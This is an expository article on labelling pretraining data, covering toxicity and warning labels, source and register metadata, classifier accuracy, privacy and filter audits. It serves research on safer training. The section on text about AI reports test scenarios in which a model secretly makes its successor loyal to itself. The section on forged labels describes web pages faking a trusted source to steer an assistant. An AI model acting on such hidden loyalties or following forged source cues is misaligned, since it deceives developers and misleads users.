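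Strong steering raised the loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23 in the model trained with 4chan text, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 14 to 25. Weak steering hardly changed the loss.

Li and colleagues also tried Nvidia's labels. Written labels lowered toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on another set of prompts, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on the prompts in the table. Nvidia's team had used the same collection of prompts, though with a different measure. C4 contains little toxic text, so there may have been too little to label.

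It is also unclear whether the benefit came from the toxicity of the 4chan text. Posts on 4chan are informal, short and argumentative, so adding them also changed the mix of registers. Training another model with the same amount of friendly forum text instead would separate the two explanations.

### Compliance with harmful requests

A model can be polite while explaining how to commit fraud. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) address this problem more directly. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. A language model then rewrote pages with moderate scores to explain the risks, and turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. It then turned those dialogues into moral lessons in the style of educational web pages.

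The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and finally trained them briefly on school mathematics. This last step often weakens a model's refusals, even though the material is harmless. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
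|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Full method, with warning labels | about 8% |

Removing all harmful material from the web text made the model less safe than leaving the text unfiltered. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material can't learn how to respond to it.

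The warning label is a special token inserted at a random 5% of token positions in harmful text. The prompt does not contain it. As the model writes, a search program called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and checks how likely each is to produce the warning token next. It discards the half most likely to do so and continues with the most fluent of the rest.

A model that saw the token only in later training complied with about 30% of the requests, while one that saw it throughout pretraining complied with about 8%. The 8% figure seems to come from the full method, which also includes rewritten pages, so those pages probably explain part of the gap.

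The rewriting destroys register and source information. In one example, an archive page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became an invented conversation between a child and a parent, and its opening mentions neither the town nor the year. Labelling the original page instead would have preserved both the facts and the kind of document.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same materials to study timing. The altered and labelled text was introduced at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never, leaving only safe pages. With ordinary text generation, the base model that saw only safe pages was the least safe, and starting after 20% or 60% worked best. With SafeBeam, introducing the labels at the start generally worked best, and it also let probes separate safe from unsafe text most cleanly.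 SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between the token and harmful text, which longer exposure would strengthen.

The model trained only on safe pages also did worse on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, answering 6.0% of questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model whose training included the altered text from the start. Single scores like these are noisy, and average scores over seven benchmarks differed by only about one point.

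### Text about AI

The corpus also contains text about AI systems, from research papers on deceptive models to novels about murderous computers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model imitates the AI systems described in its training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They used a word filter to remove most text about AI from one model's data. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave either well or badly in difficult situations.

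The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often the base models picked the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
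|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples helped much more than removing text about AI, and they also helped in situations the documents had not covered. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that guessed would pick the bad action half the time, so the 51% rate may mean only that the model had no preference. Bad examples also did not increase the rate of bad actions in situations the documents had not covered.

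The invented documents were research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. The main results don't separate these genres, so they can't show whether a novel about a treacherous computer influences a model as much as a sober report does. If genre matters, labelling the novel as fiction might reduce its influence without removing it. The experiments on trusted sources make this plausible, since models internalised statements from some sources more than others, but nobody has tested it on text about AI.

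The documents about well-behaved AI, like the refusals and moral lessons in *Safety Pretraining*, give reasons for avoiding bad actions. A judgement in the text doesn't depend on a label in the prompt, which may be why it changes a model's default behaviour more than Nvidia's labels did.

Some of Tice and colleagues' questions involve deception, which is the closest these experiments come to testing honesty. But choosing the honest option in an invented scenario is different from giving true answers. The best available evidence on how source labels affect the truth of answers is MeCo's TruthfulQA scores, which rose and fell without a clear pattern.

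### Labels that call up bad text

A model trained with toxicity labels learns to recognise toxic text as well as non-toxic text. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who puts the toxic label in front of a prompt will get toxic text. In their corpus, 4.14% of the samples were toxic, so an ideal model without labels would produce toxic text about 4% of the time when unprompted. An ideal model given the toxic label would do so nearly every time, or about 24 times as often.

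Developers can partly prevent users from invoking a label if it is a reserved token, as in Korbak and colleagues' method. They can stop the tokenizer from producing that token from a user's message, and they can block the model from writing it. Neither measure works on a model that people run on their own computers. But these people don't need a label, because they can get offensive text from an ordinary model by giving it an offensive prompt or training it on offensive text.

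The objection is more serious for dangerous knowledge. A label can make a model less likely to write out the steps for making a weapon, but the model still has to learn those steps to predict the labelled page. Tice and colleagues cite earlier research in which careful filtering kept models from learning particular technical topics, and they suggest both adding good examples and selectively removing text. Keeping labelled insults is much less risky, because everyone already knows how to insult people.

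### Forged labels

Source labels made of ordinary text, such as MeCo's web addresses, are easy to forge because any user can type them. Someone could put en.wikipedia.org above a false claim about magnesium to try to make the model continue in an authoritative tone. A web page could do the same to an assistant that reads it during a search. None of these teams tested such an attack.

Reserved tokens would help here too, because the developer's software could add the real address of each page and treat any address inside the page as plain text. The model would still have to learn the difference, and MeCo's cooldown could make this harder. The cooldown trains the model on pages with no genuine label in front, and some of those pages may begin with an address in their text.

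People can also forge quality labels before training. A supplement seller, for example, can get a good label by writing like an encyclopedia. The classifier that assigns the labels can misjudge honest writers too. Prabhumoye and colleagues warn that the Perspective API is biased against marginalised communities, and a model trained with labels based on it would learn to associate those communities' language with toxicity.

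SafeBeam is less exposed to forgery by users because it relies on the model's own estimate of how likely the warning token is to come next, but it requires the developer to control how the model generates text.

### Does later training erase the effect?

Labels in the corpus may still affect safety after chat training, even though chat training aims directly at safe behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests after training on refusals, whatever their pretraining text. The difference between them returned after the brief training on mathematics, when the ordinary model's compliance rate nearly quadrupled and the safety-pretrained models' rates rose only slightly.

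Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same chat training on over two million conversations, followed by preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model picked the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base training preserved most of the benefit, so a developer could add them to an existing model. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that a model can be easier to correct after training on bad examples. A base model's behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to the finished assistant's.

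In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, models also leaked less personal information when labelling started earlier. The leakage score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth.

A model may stop using source labels after chat training, because that training puts every conversation into the same format, without web addresses. Maini and colleagues guarded against this by including some text with the warning token in the chat training. Gao and colleagues didn't study what later training does to MeCo, so it isn't known whether putting en.wikipedia.org in front of a prompt would still reduce toxicity in a finished assistant.

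## How could a corpus keep register and source information?

A corpus can keep register and source information in a record stored next to each document's text. Software can then combine the two into training text at the start of a run, so a developer can try different labels, or none, without extracting the pages again.

### What a record would contain

Here is an invented record for the pharmacist's reply in the magnesium thread.

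| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Domain | sleepforum.example |
| Original page | Archive file and position in it |
| Dates | Posted 14 March 2021; crawled 2 June 2023 |
| Place in thread | "Magnesium for sleep?", post 4 of 6, replies to post 3 |
| Register probabilities | Interactive discussion 0.93; opinion 0.48 (advice 0.44); informational description 0.12 |
| Register classifier | Name and version |
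| Extraction | Program, version and settings |
| Filter history | Language: keep. Short lines: remove. Educational score 1.6: remove |
| Near-copies found | 2 |
| Personal information | One user name, with its position in the text |

The filter history lists what each filter would do to the post, but the post stays in the corpus, so each developer can decide which filters to apply. The classifier's version matters because labels can change between releases. Oepen and colleagues retrained the register classifier for HPLT's third release, so the same page may have different labels in the second and third releases.

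With a probability threshold of 0.4, the record could produce this training text:

```
Source: sleepforum.example
Date: March 2021
Kind of text: forum discussion, advice
Thread: Magnesium for sleep?
Post 4, replying to post 3:
The trials were small, and an upset stomach is common at that dose.
```

The label comes first because it seems to influence belief most there. Some of the training text would have no label, so that the model also learns to work without one. The filter history stays in the record. Fan and colleagues found that adding more labels to a web address cancelled the address's benefit, so a developer should test each field separately before combining them.

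A 30-token label adds 3% to the length of a 1,000-token article but 75% to a 40-token forum post. Training on whole threads would reduce this overhead, with one label at the top of each thread and a short note before each post identifying the post it answers.

### What existing corpora record

Several corpora already have parts of such a record. HPLT's third release has 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) presents 24 trillion tokens of web text sorted by a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories that each have a fixed list of labels. *CLASSLA-web 2.0*, a collection of South Slavic web corpora described in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026), has a genre and a topic for every text.

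In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) published labels for over three billion documents in existing corpora, including HPLT 3.0 and Nemotron-CC. They argue that a single quality score mixes several properties and can't be interpreted.

| Corpus or label set | What it records | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| HPLT | Address, crawl time, place in the archive, register probabilities, quality score, positions of personal information | Second release leaves out readers' comments and tables |
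| RedPajama v2 | Scores from several quality filters, with nothing filtered out | No register labels |
| Common Corpus | Address and licence for most documents, language, collection | Its six collections, such as "Open Government", are much broader than registers |
| Essential-Web v1.0 | A main label and an optional second label in each category | At most two labels per category |
| CLASSLA-web 2.0 | One of nine genres and one of 17 topics | A single genre even for mixed texts |
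| propella-1 | Several properties of each document | Its developers used another model's labels as the reference |

HPLT's records come closest to the invented one. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* explains that the second release gives the classifier's certainty with each label, so users can set their own threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, 23.6% of English documents have several labels and 2.5% have none. But HPLT's developers set the extraction program to drop comments and tables, though it can keep both, so a news page in HPLT lacks its readers' replies.

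Common Corpus has the best information on origin and licensing. For its cultural heritage texts it also records the year of creation, so a developer could train a model only on text from before a chosen date. However, its records can't fill the gaps in ordinary web corpora. Langlais and colleagues compared it with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb and found an overlap of less than 2% of pages.

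### How well classifiers assign registers

Researchers usually measure these classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall. For the label "interactive discussion", precision $P$ is the share of pages with the label that really are discussions, and recall $R$ is the share of discussions that get the label. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The micro average pools all labels, so common registers dominate it. The macro average gives every register the same weight.

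Henriksson and colleagues trained a classifier with 561 million parameters on pages in English, Finnish, French, Swedish and Turkish. With all 25 register labels, its micro average was 77% and its macro average 71%. Training only on pages with a single register raised these figures to 79% and 73%. The best earlier result for English was 68%, though with 47 subregisters instead of 16. When two experts labelled the same Finnish, French or Swedish pages, they agreed 78% to 84% of the time, so the classifier is close to human agreement.

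It did less well in languages missing from its register training. In 11 such languages it averaged 66%, ranging from 51% in Japanese to 82% in Urdu. Most of these test sets had fewer than 200 pages, so the figures for individual languages are rough. But a developer who applies one threshold to a hundred languages will get much better labels in some than in others.

A simpler set of labels doesn't necessarily improve classification scores. The nine-genre classifier used for CLASSLA-web 2.0 scored 85% across European languages on its own benchmark, with macro averages of 89% in Croatian and 94% in Slovenian. When Henriksson and colleagues converted their labels to the same nine genres, their scores stayed around 75% to 77%. The CLASSLA-web classifier's higher scores may therefore come partly from easier test pages.

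Scores for individual registers vary more. Henriksson, Hellström and Laippala (2025), in *Analyzing register variation in web texts through automatic segmentation*, report the following F1 scores for the eight main registers in English. For the last column, they used a program to remove pages with doubtful labels before training and testing.

| Register | All pages | Doubtful pages removed |
|---|---|---|
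| Lyrical | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Interactive discussion | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Narrative | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Informational description | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Spoken | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Opinion | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| How-to or instructions | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Informational persuasion | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Forum threads are among the easiest pages to recognise. Informational persuasion, which includes advertisements written as information, is the hardest, and ordinary readers also agreed least about it.

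The last column is too optimistic. The program flags pages where a classifier's prediction strongly disagrees with the human label, so removing those pages raises a classifier's score almost by definition. In the 16-language study, removing doubtful pages raised the score from 77% to 91%, and the researchers took this as evidence that the web is ambiguous. That may be true, but someone labelling a whole corpus has to label the ambiguous pages too, and the classifier trained without them scored only 59% on the full test set.

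Most of these classifiers also process only the first 512 tokens of a page, so they can miss a request to order that comes at the end of a long advertisement.

### Pages that change register partway through

Hybrid pages cause many of the errors. The 16-language classifier scored 80% on pages with one register and 66% on hybrids. A classifier trained and tested only on hybrids scored 82%, so Henriksson and colleagues conclude that the hard part is recognising that a page is a hybrid. The higher score doesn't make labelling easier in practice, because nobody separates the hybrids in advance.

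A corpus could also label the parts of a page separately. The program used in the 2025 segmentation study considers every sentence boundary as a possible split. It compares the classifier's register probabilities for all the text before and after the boundary, then for two sentences on each side, then for five. If the predicted registers differ enough, it splits the page at the best boundary and repeats the process on each part, up to four times.

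In one blog post, the program separated the story of a dish called the "taco dog" from the recipe, while the human label for the whole post was just "instructions". Two experts checked 75 documents and rated the boundaries 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5 on average. The program did not split about 74% of documents.

Source labels are also more accurate when they apply to segments of a page. If a news site prints readers' comments below an article, a label for the whole page attributes the comments to the newspaper and gives their register as "news report". In the training data, a commenter's false claim would then look like the newspaper's own reporting.

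A classifier trained on segments scored 0.89, compared with 0.86 for whole documents. But the earlier classifier, not people, labeled the segments, so the higher score mainly shows that one classifier can learn another's labels. The researchers also note that headings and horizontal lines often mark a change of register, but their corpus no longer had them. A corpus builder could split pages more reliably during extraction, while this structure is still available.

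### What errors do to a label

A label's precision depends on how common its register is in the corpus. Suppose a test set has 100,000 pages, of which 1,000 are spoken text, and a classifier has 71% precision and recall. It finds 710 of the spoken pages and wrongly labels 290 other pages as spoken. If a web corpus has only 200 spoken pages per 100,000, the classifier finds 142 of them and, at the same error rate, wrongly labels about 290 others. Only about a third of the pages labelled "spoken" would then be spoken text.

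A model trained with the label $r$ learns a mixture,

$$P(x\mid \text{label } r)=\pi\,P(x\mid r)+(1-\pi)\,P(x\mid \text{mislabelled as } r),$$

where $\pi$ is the label's precision. Random errors would only weaken the label, but a register classifier's errors are unlikely to be random. The sales pages that it mistakes for information are the best disguised ones. If 10% of pages are sales pages and 27% are informational, and the classifier labels half of the sales pages "informational", then 5 in every 32 pages with that label are trying to sell something. This is about 16%, and the label makes those pages look more neutral than they would without one.

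If a corpus stores the classifier's probability for each register label, developers can leave out labels that fall below a threshold. The threshold can be higher for labels that readers associate with reliability, such as "encyclopedia article". Developers should first check the probabilities against pages that people have labelled, because a classifier can give a wrong label a high probability.

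### What labels cost

If a corpus keeps each document's web address, it already has the domain name, but register labels require a classifier. HPLT's team used 36,700 GPU hours to label its second release, about a third of the project's total. The release has 21 billion documents, so the classifier processed roughly 570,000 documents per GPU hour.

Labels written by a chat model take far more computing power to produce. Gao and colleagues used the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to describe each document's topic and genre in a few words. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it. Reading therefore took about 16 billion operations per token, while training their 1.6-billion-parameter model took about 9.6 billion. The labelling model read only the first 1,024 tokens of each document. If those tokens made up 60% of the text,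 labelling used about as much computing power as training, which took 1,536 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

On benchmarks, the descriptions worked about as well as domain names, which require no labeling. But the extra computation matters less for larger models. Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 420 billion operations per token, so producing the same labels would add at most 4% to the training computation, and other teams could reuse them. For most corpora, it makes sense to store the domain for every page, run a small register classifier once, and use chat models only on samples.

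### Reliability ratings or neutral description

A record could also rate how reliable the source is. Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, show what this can involve. They trained a model to score statements from 0.1 to 1 and took the initial scores from three organisations that rate news outlets:

$$0.4\times\text{Media Bias/Fact Check}+0.35\times\text{Ad Fontes}+0.25\times\text{NewsGuard}.$$

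Each statement inherits its source's score, so a correct football result from a poorly rated site scores lower than a mistake in a well-rated newspaper.

Chandra and colleagues needed more examples with middling scores, so they damaged texts and lowered their scores to match. If the base score is 0.9, replacing words with their opposites lowers it to 0.36, and misspelling common words lowers it to about 0.77, even though the misspellings change no facts. They cite earlier research linking poor writing to unreliable content, but a model trained on these scores would also learn to give lower scores to the writing of people who spell badly.

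News ratings also don't cover most of the web. None of the three organisations is likely to have rated the patients' forum, and a single score couldn't reflect that its members know more about side effects than about clinical trials. The ratings depend on the raters' methods and change over time.

A neutral description such as "patients' forum, reply by a member" is easier to check than a rating, but the model then has to learn which sources are reliable and may get this wrong. In the small experiments on trust, models learned to rely on sources that agreed with other training text, whether or not that text was true. Neutral descriptions are still the better default, because a wrong rating would affect every claim from a source. If curators do store ratings, they should record the rater, the date and the subjects covered, and keep the rating out of the training text until a test shows that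 it makes answers more accurate.

A corpus can directly record facts about reliability that apply to a single document and that anyone can verify, such as whether a journal has retracted an article.

### Privacy and communities

A detailed record can make people easier to identify. HPLT marks the positions of email addresses, phone numbers and similar details so that users can mask them, while Common Corpus removed personal information from the text. Neither measure protects Ines if her post's record includes the thread's full URL, because anyone could open the page and read her username.

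For forums, the public record could contain the domain, the month, and numbers in place of user names. The full URL could be kept in a separate file with restricted access, because curators would need it to extract the page again or to find a post whose author wants it removed. The public record would then lack full URLs, which were the most useful labels in Fan and colleagues' experiments. On a health forum, the privacy risk seems more important than a small gain on benchmarks.

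A label can also harm a whole community. If most training pages labelled "patients' forum" contain bad advice, a model may give less weight to the pharmacist's correct reply because of where it appeared. Dialect labels are riskier still. The classifier that Deas and colleagues used to find African American Language was often wrong even when its confidence score was high, so a model trained with its labels would associate the community with lists of search terms and advertisers' imitations of the dialect.

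Labeling the situation in which people wrote is safer than guessing who they were. A community's own name for its site is a fair label, unlike a classifier's guess about the writers' race or education. Developers can test for harm by showing a model the same invented claim under different community labels and asking how likely it is to be true. If the model rates the claim as less likely under one label, they should check whether that community's record of accuracy justifies the difference.

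### Auditing filters by register

Even a developer who trains without labels can use register information to see what the filters remove. A register-balanced audit takes an equal number of unfiltered pages from each register, follows them through the pipeline and reports the share that survives each step. If a step $i$ keeps a fraction $k_{r,i}$ of the pages in register $r$ that reach it, the overall keep rate is

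$$K_r=\prod_i k_{r,i}.$$

Here is an invented report.

| Step | Forum | Commercial | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and length rules | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Deduplication | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| Quality filter | 7% | 5% | 35% |
| Overall | 4% | 2% | 30% |

The overall rates show heavy losses of forum pages, and the rates for each step show where those losses occur. The quality filter causes most of them, but the length rules remove many short replies before it runs, so a developer who relaxed only the quality filter would not recover those replies.

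The register labels have to come from before the first filter, because cleaning can remove the lines that identify a register. Classification errors also make filters look fairer than they are. If 15% of the pages labelled "forum" are really informational, the audit would show a keep rate of

$$0.85\times4\%+0.15\times30\%=7.9\%,$$

almost twice the true rate. Checking a few hundred labels by hand would give an estimate of the error, which the developer could then correct for.

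With 1,000 pages per register, the standard error of a 4% keep rate is about 0.6 percentage points. The main difficulty is finding enough pages in rare registers. If 0.2% of pages are spoken text, a developer has to classify about 500,000 pages to find 1,000 of them, which would take about an hour on one GPU at HPLT's speed. HPLT's second release includes the text before and after its cleaning rules were applied, so anyone can run this part of the audit.
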